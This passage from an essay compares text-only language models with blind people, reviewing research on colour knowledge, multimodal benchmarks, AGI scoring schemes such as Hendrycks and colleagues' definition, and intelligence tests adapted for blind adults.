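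Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used this method on 18 common colour words. To measure how similar the colours look to people, they used 330 colour samples that 51 people had named. They placed each word on a three-dimensional map of colour, where distance reflects how different two colours look, at the average position of the samples people used it for. To measure how similar the words are in text, they used the lists of numbers that represent words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early text-only models. The best τ was 0.33, the same as in the example, so the two orderings agreed on about two comparisons out of three. Simple counts of neighbouring words gave a τ between 0.11 and 0.17. When the researchers shuffled the colours at random, the match disappeared.

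The researchers' second method, which worked much better, was to find a formula that turns the numbers representing a word into a position on the colour map. The share of the variation in position it explained was up to 0.78 higher for the real colours than for shuffled ones. But even simple word counts scored about 0.7, and the researchers fitted the formula using the true positions of other colours. This shows that someone who already has a map of colour can recover its rough layout from text, but not that the model has such a map and uses it.

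Abdou and colleagues also found that the match was usually better for warm colours than for cool ones, and worse for colour words that tend to appear in fixed combinations, which makes sense because a phrase like "red tape" gives no information about the colour. These models were tiny by present standards, and the result matters now mainly because they were trained without images. More recently, *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* reached a similar conclusion about the senses in general, and cites the view that the statistics of language contain knowledge people gained from direct experience, which would include what sighted writers learned about colour by seeing it.

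### Six kinds of sensation

Later models can answer questions, so researchers can ask them how alike two colours are instead of examining their internal numbers. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical notes, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds. Each question included three example ratings from people, and each model rated every pair ten times.

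The best model's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for instruments. The researchers could draw the colour wheel from GPT-4's colour ratings. The pitch ratings formed a spiral because the models, like many listeners, rated notes an octave apart as especially similar.

The three highest figures are for sensations that a researcher can describe to a model with a number (a frequency, a level in decibels or a colour code). Consonants, tastes and instruments must be described with letters or words. This pattern may be partly accidental, because people also agree less with one another about consonants. Their reliability is 0.63, so 0.57 is close to the best a model could do. Still, a model that compares two frequencies may be doing arithmetic, and the same concern applies to colour.

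### Whether GPT-4 learned from text alone

Hauptman and colleagues say the version of GPT-4 they used was text-only and learned exclusively from text. Marjieh and colleagues say GPT-4 learned from images and text together. Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data*, note that the version they used accepts only text but may have had images in its training. A model that accepts only text can therefore still have learned from images. The comparison with a person blind from birth requires a model that learned only from text. A GPT-4 that had images in its training but could not receive new ones would be more like someone who lost their sight later in life.

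Images seem to have made little difference to GPT-4's colour ratings. Marjieh and colleagues found that its two predecessors averaged about 0.69 on colour and that GPT-4 beat that average by 0.15. It improved by similar amounts on pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). GPT-4 can't have learned much about pitch from pictures, so better training on text is the more likely cause of the gains.

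In another of their experiments, people and models named 330 colours by choosing from fifteen names, in English or Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue, *sinij*, and light blue, *goluboj*. When answering in Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues roughly as Russian speakers do, and so did GPT-3.5, which was trained without images. GPT-4 didn't fully match people in either language. In English, for example, it most often chose "turquoise" for 46 of the colours, while people did so for only 15.

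In the three-way comparison with blind people, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that images influenced GPT-4's answers. But its answers within the pairs resembled blind people's more than sighted people's, which would be surprising if it had learned about storybooks mainly from pictures of them. Repeating the experiment with a model whose training material is public would settle the question.

### Colours written as numbers

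The other complication applies even to a model trained without images. Web pages describe colours with codes such as #FF0000 for red. The first two characters after the # give the amount of red light, the next two green and the last two blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255 written in base 16. Red is therefore (255, 0, 0), the usual orange, #FFA500, is (255, 165, 0), and blue is (0, 0, 255). If these numbers are treated as coordinates, the distance between red and orange is 165, and the distance between red and blue is √(255² + 255²), or about 361. Anyone who can do this calculation can say that red is more like orange than like blue, even without knowing that the codes describe colours.

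Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* why colour codes in text matter. The codes appear in the instructions for drawing a web page, surrounded by the page's ordinary sentences. A model that learns from such pages can connect words with exact shades, almost as if it had a picture. Blind people hardly ever learn about colour this way, because nobody listens to millions of codes, although a blind web designer might know a few dozen.

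Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 codes in their main colour test. When they replaced the codes with colour names, the correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.79, so the model didn't need a code in the question. But it could still have relied on codes from its training. The names came from an online tool that converts codes to names, and they included "guppie green" and "vivid gamboge", which most people have probably never used in conversation. GPT-4 may have known them mainly from tables that list the codes beside them. In a third, more convincing version, the researchers showed colours to 17 people, collected the words the colours brought to mind, and gave GPT-4 only those words. The correlation was 0.53, much lower but well above zero.

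GPT-4 also became worse at naming colours, though not at rating their similarity, when the researchers described the colours with a different system of coordinates. They suspect that it had relied heavily on web colour codes to name them.

Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated each of 71 colours with concepts such as "carrot", "justice" and "sandstorm". Its ratings correlated strongly with people's, and more strongly than those of earlier methods that estimate such associations from images. When the researchers used GPT-4's ratings to choose colours for charts, people sometimes found those colours easier to interpret than colours chosen using human ratings. This result is impressive, but both complications apply to it, since the researchers call GPT-4 multimodal and used codes to specify the colours.

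The codes are still text, so a model can legitimately use them. But they make it harder to say that language, in the sense of what people say to each other, taught the model about colour, because a colour code is closer to an instrument reading. The blind physicist could also learn from a long list of such readings, but the blind adults in these studies hadn't.

### Pink parties and burgundy meetings

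The first of these complications doesn't apply to the study of colour metaphors, because its model was GPT-3.5. Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* reports that more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men took part. They picked which of twelve colours best and least matched words like "shame", "math" and the invented "gricker". The researchers also put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times.

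Between 20 and 40 per cent of the men in each group chose the same colour for a given word, compared with about 8 per cent expected from guessing. They most often chose blue for "math" and grey for "gricker". GPT-3.5 also chose blue for "math", more consistently than people did, but it chose green for "gricker". Its consistency may not mean much, because asking one model the same question a hundred times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking a hundred people.

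*Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?* (McNulty, 2025) describes a second part of the study, about metaphors. Professional painters were better than other people at interpreting unfamiliar ones. ChatGPT did well with "it was a very pink party", saying that people associate pink with happiness and love, but had more trouble with "the meeting made him burgundy". It also did badly when asked for opposites: GPT-3.5 gave purple as the opposite of "math", while people most often gave pink.

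The researchers see this as evidence that people use their experience of colour to understand colour words. Their best evidence comes from the painters, who read much the same English as everyone else but handle colour every day. But painters also talk and read about colour far more than most people, so their advantage could come partly from language. The colour-blind men's associations were very similar to those of men with normal vision, which the researchers hadn't expected and which counts against their view. This finding shows only that ordinary colour vision isn't necessary, though, since the study included nobody who had been blind from birth.

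Nobody can say what the opposite colour of "math" really is, so GPT-3.5's failure to guess what most people would choose is more a failure to predict people than an error about colour. Douglas Guilbeault, one of the researchers, doubts that more text would fix this, arguing that GPT-3.5 had already learned from virtually the entire internet. But GPT-4's better results on colour similarity, pitch and taste suggest that training can get more out of text than GPT-3.5 did. It would be worth testing a current model on phrases such as "burgundy meeting".

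### What models gain from images

If training on images improves a model's thinking, it should also improve the model's answers to questions without pictures. Early research found large gains on a limited kind of question. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) compared text-only models with the text-processing parts of models trained to match captions to pictures. When asked for the usual colours of 52 things, the models with image training were right 84 to 94 per cent of the time, and the text-only models were right 20 to 49 per cent of the time.

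They were also much worse at ordinary language. Given a sentence with a missing verb and ten possible answers, one version of BERT chose correctly 91 per cent of the time. The models with image training scored between 12 and 21 per cent, not much better than guessing. The comparison favours BERT, because its training consisted largely of filling gaps in sentences. Even so, the image training had supplied facts about appearance without making the models better at language. Pictures are a good source of the facts that people leave out of their sentences. A photograph of a banana, for example, shows that it is yellow whether or not the caption mentions it.

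A fairer comparison is between a language model and a version of the same model with added image training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four such pairs in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining something, and gave them to the models as text. The questions include how the hue of burgundy differs from red, which fruit has the roughest skin, and which way the opening of a 7 faces after you rotate it. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

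| Language model | Questions about sight: text-only | Questions about sight: with images | Other senses: text-only | Other senses: with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32.6 | 35.3 | 52.4 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.4 | 35.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39.9 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 52.8 | 54.5 | 86.3 | 87.5 |

Adding images raised the overall score on these questions by an average of 2.3 points. Moving from the smaller Qwen2 text-only model to the larger one raised it by 13 points.

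People scored 85 per cent on questions about sight and 88 per cent on those about hearing, touch, taste and smell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study, scored 60 and 92 per cent. It did slightly better than people on the other four senses and far worse on sight, the only sense for which it had any input. This suggests that models don't need a sense to answer questions about it. The gap is probably there because people often write that pineapples are rough and coffee is bitter, but almost never write down which way the lower half of a 3 opens. Many of the sight questions are about rotating, folding or cutting shapes, and the models did worst on these. They did better on questions about colour, and people got only 66 per cent of one group of colour questions right.

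Further training on text also helped one model more than images had helped any of the four. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-Mini on some of the questions from their test, its score on the rest rose from 58 to 79 per cent. It still did much worse than people on shapes and bodies, and the same training didn't help the Qwen2 models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models' image training, which mostly used still pictures with captions, teaches them surface features and little about how things move or feel. A model that learned from video or from moving about might gain more.

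Other research gives images a larger role. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of several thousand words with people's ratings. The models matched people best on non-sensory features, such as how emotional a word is, less well on sensory features, and worst on features that involve moving the body. Mukherjee and colleagues cite this study as one of two that found multimodal models match people's judgements of concepts better than text-only models do. A model's word ratings can probably become more like a sighted person's without the model getting much better at answering questions about those words.

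Images don't always improve a model's judgements, even about colour. When Marjieh and colleagues showed GPT-4 pictures of the colours, its similarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.77, slightly below the 0.79 it reached from names alone. The picture version included no example ratings, which may account for the difference. At least for these 14 colours, the names already carried nearly all the useful information.

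A model can often recognise what is in a photograph from a description, though it does better when it sees the photograph. Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 with image input to sort 2,500 photographs into 86 categories, and it was right 90 per cent of the time. A version that received only the tags people had attached to the photographs online, with the category name removed, was right 70 per cent of the time, although it also had three examples from each category, which the first version lacked. When the researchers replaced the category names with made-up words, so that the model could rely less on its earlier training, its accuracy fell to 37 per cent. Like a blind person who asks a friend what a picture shows, the version with tags depends on someone else having looked at it.

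### Failures that look like blindness

Researchers sometimes blame missing senses for a failure that has another cause. In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) compare text-only models to Mary in her black-and-white room. They gave models 50 examples of two groups of phrases and asked which group a new phrase belonged to. The groups differed in how the words look or sound. One group might have a capital letter in the wrong place, for instance, or consist of palindromes or rhymes. The six text-only models averaged between 45 and 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Larger models and more examples made little difference.

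A blind person who reads braille can spot a misplaced capital or a palindrome, because braille shows every letter. Language models usually receive text in chunks of several letters, each represented by a single number, so the spelling is partly hidden from them. This limitation is different from being unable to see. Lee and Lim found that GPT-4 at first scored above 80 per cent, which might have meant that image training helps. They couldn't reproduce this score a few weeks later, although GPT-4o, a later multimodal model, did about as well as GPT-4 had at first, and they couldn't explain why.

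### Where multimodal models still go wrong

Leading models now do very well on questions in text, and their remaining mistakes on simple tasks mostly involve pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

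The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. To measure reliability, the researchers also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and worked out how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. The best five averaged 86 per cent on this measure, about the same as a model with a 99 per cent chance of being right each time, which would get all sixteen answers right 85 per cent of the time.

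Visual errors accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). The choice of questions partly explains this. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, and 58 per cent of the final set came with an image, so more than half of the mistakes would be on questions with images even if mistakes were spread evenly. But the models were also less reliable on those questions. The best nine passed 83 to 97 per cent of the text-only sets and 64 to 89 per cent of those with images.

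Giving a model more time to reason hardly improves its answers to visual questions. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55 per cent of the sets when it reasoned briefly and 98 per cent when it reasoned at length. On visual questions, it went from 67 to 70 per cent. It seems to misread the picture at the start. If it miscounts the mugs in a picture, for example, careful reasoning from that count still gives a wrong answer.

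Kelly and colleagues also found that, among the questions they first considered, people were most accurate on the visual ones and least accurate on the mathematical and rule-following ones, while the order was reversed for the models. People almost never miscount a few objects in front of them, but they do make mistakes when listing every capital letter in a sentence.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a test of intuitive judgements about pictures. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53 per cent came from misperceiving what was visible, 41 per cent from misjudging what was only implied, and 5 per cent from errors in abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides seeing into 21 abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them, but ranked behind the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

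These results make it hard to argue that models reason well because they can process images, since they reason best on tasks without images. Images may still have helped during training, but nobody has published a version of GPT-6 Astra trained only on text to compare it with. The models' weakness on visual tasks may not last. On the visual sets in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra passed 74 per cent and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 90 per cent.

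## How measures of general intelligence treat a missing sense

Whether a model's trouble with pictures counts against its general intelligence depends on the measure, and researchers have not agreed on one. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was already here, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The best-known proposed measures differ a good deal in how they treat a blind adult and a text-only model.

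### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an environment is a program that sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The sum covers every environment that a computer could produce.

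Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and an agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in each would score 0.8 × 7/8, or 0.7. Suppose also that in the 2-bit environment a coloured light shows which lever gives the reward. A blind agent has to guess, so her expected reward there is only 0.4 and her score falls to 0.6. If somebody connects the light to a buzzer, her score goes back up to 0.7.

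The formula doesn't determine which figure is her real intelligence. If her eyes are part of the agent, blindness lowers her score somewhat. If the agent is only her brain, her eyes belong to the environment, and her blindness isn't a fact about her intelligence. The agent in this theory receives symbols, and it makes no difference whether they began as light or as sound. This favours a text-only model, which already takes in symbols and can receive anything a camera records as a list of numbers, though it would still have to use those numbers well.

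Nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a model, because no program can work out K for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can give an agent a very high or very low score.

### Learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at almost anything. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two learners start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds of practice and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent.

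A blind adult does well under this definition. She can't learn skills that need sight, but she learns other skills from about as little experience as anyone else, and sometimes from less, since she misses what other people pick up by looking. A text-only model does less well because it has read more than any person could, and all that reading counts as experience. Its lack of senses doesn't matter much. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach similarly says that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the whole internet.

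Chollet's test, ARC, consists of puzzles with small grids of coloured squares. The solver has to work out from a few examples the rule that turns one grid into another. The files represent each colour by a digit from 0 to 9, so a text-only model can attempt the puzzles. A blind person could do them with textured tiles. The puzzles assume basic knowledge of objects, counting and shapes, but nothing specific to colour.

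The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software, and 99.9 per cent with software that kept the model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next. According to AGI Society, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The improvement between GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from memory, with no change to the model's senses. ARC Prize warns that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is generally intelligent. The number of actions used in the test also doesn't show how much experience went into training, which is the part of Chollet's definition that is hardest for models to satisfy.

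### Levels of ability

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists their thresholds: a "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The thresholds apply to a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues think physical abilities make a system more general but aren't necessary for it to be general.

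Because the definition requires only "most" non-physical tasks, it does not exclude a blind adult, who can do most of them. It may or may not exclude a text-only model, because recognising a face or a voice is also a non-physical task. As with the "almost all" definition that Chen and colleagues start from, the answer depends on how many such tasks are on the list, which Morris and colleagues leave open.

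*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* replaces the division between narrow and general with five levels of generality. A system at the highest level can do all human cognitive tasks in every domain. Taken literally, this definition excludes every blind adult and probably every sighted adult too.

Several of the same Google DeepMind researchers have since outlined a possible test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give people and AI systems the same tasks, then report what share of the people each system beats on each faculty. They say a system that lags behind people on even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence.

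Perception is one of the ten, but Burnell and colleagues add in a footnote that a system may not need every sensory modality to behave intelligently, although each extra one probably helps. They leave out the details of touch, smell and the sense of temperature because it isn't clear how much these matter. They also treat text as a modality of its own. People can take in text only through another sense, such as sight or, with braille, touch, whereas a language model receives it directly. On this view, a text-only model perceives something, and Burnell and colleagues ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

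The researchers don't explain how to combine a zero for vision with a good score for text. Their human comparison group should be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, so it would include some blind people. But everyone in the group should also do the tasks under the same conditions, which isn't possible for a blind person and a sighted person doing a picture task. The researchers would have to leave the blind person out, give her a zero or change the task.

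### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scoring. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many mental tests correlate. Each of the ten abilities in the table is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

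| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to test the mind itself rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This reason seems to exclude sight too. A person needs working eyes to attempt any item in their visual section as written, even if, as they could argue, the section mostly tests thinking. Its tasks include rotating shapes, spotting what is wrong with a picture and finding a way through a maze, and it doesn't measure how sharp anyone's eyesight is.

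Imagine a blind adult who gets full marks for everything that doesn't need sight. She loses all 10 points for visual processing, and then loses more elsewhere, because many other sections contain visual items:

| Section | Points lost | What the items ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 10 | Recognising, making and reasoning about images |
| Working memory | 4 | Remembering and editing images, finding one's bearings from a video, tracking sights and sounds together |
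| On-the-spot reasoning | 2 | Pattern puzzles shown as pictures |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 2 | Naming pictures quickly, sketching designs |
| Long-term memory storage | 1 | Reproducing a diagram after two days |
| Speed | 1 | Drawing and clicking with a mouse |

That leaves her with 80 per cent. Up to seven more points depend on how strict the tester is. For instance, she could follow a film from its soundtrack, but she can't identify a face in a photograph. By the same count, Helen Keller could have scored at most about 66 per cent, only nine points above GPT-5.

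Hendrycks and colleagues don't say that a person who scores below 100 per cent lacks general intelligence, and most sighted people would score below that too. They wrote the definition for machines, but if a person can be generally intelligent with a score of 80 per cent, the same score can't by itself show that a machine isn't. We would have to look at which points the machine lost.

They say that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. Such a system would forget everyone it met, whereas one with the same total but zero for visual processing would be much more like a capable blind person. Yet Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting new memories of facts and events after surgeons removed part of his brain in 1953, later scored 112 on an intelligence test, where the average is 100. Someone could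 therefore make a parity argument about memory too, although Molaison, like Stephen Hawking, had learned a great deal before his disability began.

### What was holding GPT-5 back

If a missing sense shouldn't count against a system, we can drop the visual and auditory sections and rescale the remaining 80 points to 100. GPT-4 earned nothing in those two sections, so it keeps all 27 of its points and its score rises to about 34 per cent. GPT-5 earned 10 of its 57 points there, so it keeps 47 and its score rises to about 59 per cent. On this calculation, its trouble with images and sound lowered its score by only about two percentage points.

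The calculation is too simple, because images and sound also appear in the other sections. Dropping those items as well leaves about 65 points that a text-only model could attempt. GPT-4 would then score about 42 per cent and GPT-5 about 69 per cent, assuming that GPT-5's points for finding patterns and for quick recall came from text items. So items with images or sound account for a little over half of the 43 points GPT-5 lost.

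However, GPT-5 could take in both images and sound, and lost the points because it handled this input badly. Its largest loss was the 10 points for long-term memory storage, which requires a system to retain what it learns for days. It also lost 4 points for making things up and 6 for being slow at simple tasks that don't need a mouse. A text-only version of GPT-5, marked only on text, would still have scored far below 100 per cent.

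In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the problems with images and sound, but thought that long-term memory needed a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, who helped to write the definition, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028.

These scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, so the published scores don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do. Both models would presumably score higher on vision and reasoning.

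Other researchers think that adding up the points is the wrong method. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that strength in one ability shouldn't make up for weakness in another. It uses a family of averages:

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. The proposed measure combines the results for many values of p, and GPT-5 scores only about 24 per cent on it.

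This method heavily penalises a missing sense when p is small. Someone with full marks for nine abilities and zero for vision averages 0.90 when p is 1, 0.81 when p is 1/2 and 0.66 when p is 1/4, and the average approaches zero as p does. The method assumes that all ten abilities are essential. Blind people are the best evidence that sight isn't, so such a heavy penalty is clearly wrong for it, though it might be right for long-term memory, which people need for nearly everything they do.

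### How psychologists test blind people

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed. A standard intelligence test includes pictures to complete and patterns to copy, and a blind person would get no marks for them. Few people would consider her total score a fair measure of her intelligence.

The simplest way to test a blind person's intelligence is to use only the spoken parts of a standard test. In 1942 Samuel Hayes, an American psychologist, published a version of the Binet intelligence test for blind people that relied mainly on questions a tester could read aloud. Psychologists later did much the same with the Wechsler scales, using the parts in which people define words, explain what two things have in common, do arithmetic in their heads and repeat strings of digits. The tester usually reports the result as a verbal score rather than a full one.

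Scores on verbal questions depend a good deal on schooling and don't measure the ability to work with shapes and patterns, so psychologists made tests that blind people can take by touch. Yasujiro Ohwaki adapted a well-known test in which people copy a design with coloured blocks, replacing the colours with fabrics of different textures. The Haptic Intelligence Scale for Adult Blind (Shurrager and Shurrager, 1964) includes block designs, objects to assemble and arithmetic with beads. In Ernest Newland's Blind Learning Aptitude Test, children feel raised dots and lines and choose the pattern that completes a series.

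It is harder to decide what a score means. An IQ compares a person with a group whose average is set at 100:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − group's average) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose a blind woman scores 24 on a block test on which blind adults average 20 and sighted adults, who can look at the blocks, average 32, both with a standard deviation of 4. Her IQ on this test is 115 when she is compared with blind adults and 70 when she is compared with sighted adults. The second figure is lower mostly because eyes take in a whole design at once, while fingers have to explore it piece by piece. The higher figure compares her with people in a similar position, but not with everyone else. It also may not be very reliable, because there are few blind people to test, and they differ in when they lost their sight, how much they can still see and whether they have other disabilities.

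Blind people without other disabilities generally score about as well as sighted people on verbal scales, though scores differ on some parts. In the 1960s Murray Tillman compared blind and sighted children on the Wechsler test. The blind children did about as well in vocabulary, arithmetic and general information, but worse when they had to explain what things have in common or what to do in everyday situations. Blind people often do better than sighted people at repeating digits, perhaps because they have more practice at remembering what they hear.

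### Reasoning about space by touch

Experiments show that thinking about space doesn't depend on sight, so it makes sense to test it by touch. Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback (1976) gave people pairs of shapes to feel, with one shape in each pair turned at an angle, and asked whether the two were the same or mirror images. Sighted people who do this by looking take longer the further one shape is turned, as if they were rotating it in their minds. People blind from early in life showed the same pattern by touch, although they were slower and made more mistakes than people who had once been able to see.

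Kelli, the blind girl who looked with her hands, could also work out routes. When she was about two and a half, Landau, Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke (1981) led her from one place in a room to each of several others. She could then head in roughly the right direction from one of those other places to another, although nobody had led her along that route. To do this, she had to combine the distances and directions she had walked into something like a map.

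Tomaso Vecchi and colleagues (2004) found that people born blind could remember and transform a single spatial pattern, but had more trouble than sighted people keeping two separate patterns in mind. Sight seems to help people handle several things at once. Using touch instead of sight therefore preserves the ability but may change how well a person can use it, which is another reason to be careful with norms.

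### Changing the channel for a machine

In all these tests, psychologists measure the same ability through a different sense. To find out whether a blind person can find a pattern, they present it by touch. The obvious equivalent for a text-only model is to describe the pattern in words.

Hendrycks and colleagues test the ability to discover rules with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which one piece is missing from a grid of shapes. They give half of the marks for puzzles described in words and half for puzzles shown as pictures, because they "do not privilege any modality". Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points better on this kind of puzzle when they received it as text, and then beat most people. They also mention that models did much worse on some ARC puzzles after an engineer enlarged them without changing the logic. Both results suggest that the models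 could often reason well enough but misread the picture.

The comparison with a blind person isn't exact, though. When she feels a raised pattern, she has to work out for herself that it consists of triangles that get bigger from left to right. A model given the description "three triangles, each bigger than the last" has been told both facts. A fairer translation would be a plain grid of digits, as in ARC, where the model has to find the shapes itself.

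Some abilities can also be tested through only one sense. No touch test measures whether a person can tell red from green, so testers leave such items out for blind people. They would have to leave out much more for a text-only model. The Wechsler verbal score suggests an honest way to do this, which is to report a score for text and say that it covers only text.

Presenting a test in a different form can also show that a missing sense didn't cause a failure. Yang and colleagues gave models written questions about rotating and folding shapes. The models didn't need sight to read these questions, yet they did worst on them. People born blind can rotate shapes in their minds. On this evidence, the models of 2024 lacked an ability that blind people have, so blindness doesn't excuse the failure. They may have lacked it because they had never handled anything, but the failure still counts against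 them.

Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of systems that use one strength to hide a weakness, which they call "capability contortions". Their main example is a model that has no lasting memory and so keeps everything in a very long text. But blind people also use one strength to make up for a weakness when they navigate by sound or memorise where they have put things, and nobody calls their competence an illusion. A better objection to the model's workaround is that it uses a lot of computation and stops working after days or weeks. A workaround that is efficient and reliable should probably count as competence.

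Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving people the same tools. Under this approach, a text-only model connected to a program that describes photographs could fairly take the visual tasks, as could a blind person using an app that does the same. But their scores would then depend partly on the software, not only on the model or the person.

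### If general intelligence is not one quantity

All of these scores are based on the assumption that a person or machine can have more or less general intelligence overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny this. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. But they think there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of sorting and weighting them is arbitrary, so for any formula that gives a system one score, another formula that is about equally plausible will give it a very different score.

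The weights given to reasoning and vision can determine who scores higher overall. Suppose the blind physicist is at the 95th percentile for reasoning and scores zero for vision, while her sighted neighbour is at the 50th percentile for both. With equal weights, he is ahead by 50 to 47.5. If reasoning counts for 60 per cent and vision for 40, she is ahead by 57 to 50.

Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room by sight takes very complex processing, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it shows intelligence. They see no clear reason to put vision in the same category as solving verbal puzzles, but leaving it out would exclude a huge part of most people's thinking. They also find it anthropocentric to judge every system by the tasks that people happen to favour.

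If they are right, the parity argument still holds, but it is less interesting. Its second premise is that never having seen colour doesn't count against a blind person's general intelligence. On their view, blindness rules out some goals in some environments, which narrows her abilities in that respect, but there is no overall score for it to lower and no threshold for her to fall below. The same is true of a text-only model, so neither a missing sense nor a list of tasks it does well is enough to settle whether it is generally intelligent.

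The reply that the model lacks every sense also becomes a claim about how many goals the model can't reach, which depends on the goals being considered. A town without an airport can still be well connected, while a town with only a telephone line is connected well enough to sell insurance but not fish. A text-only model is more like the second town, so it is more useful to ask what it can do than to argue about whether it counts as generally intelligent.

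"Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence" argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures, in a pattern unlike any found in humans. On this view, a system that makes an obvious mistake may still have general intelligence, and an excellent IQ score isn't evidence of broad abilities. This makes it harder to treat a text-only model like a blind test-taker. Psychologists can infer a lot from a blind person's verbal score because verbal ability in people tends to go with other abilities. The same score from a model may be evidence of little beyond an ability to answer verbal questions.

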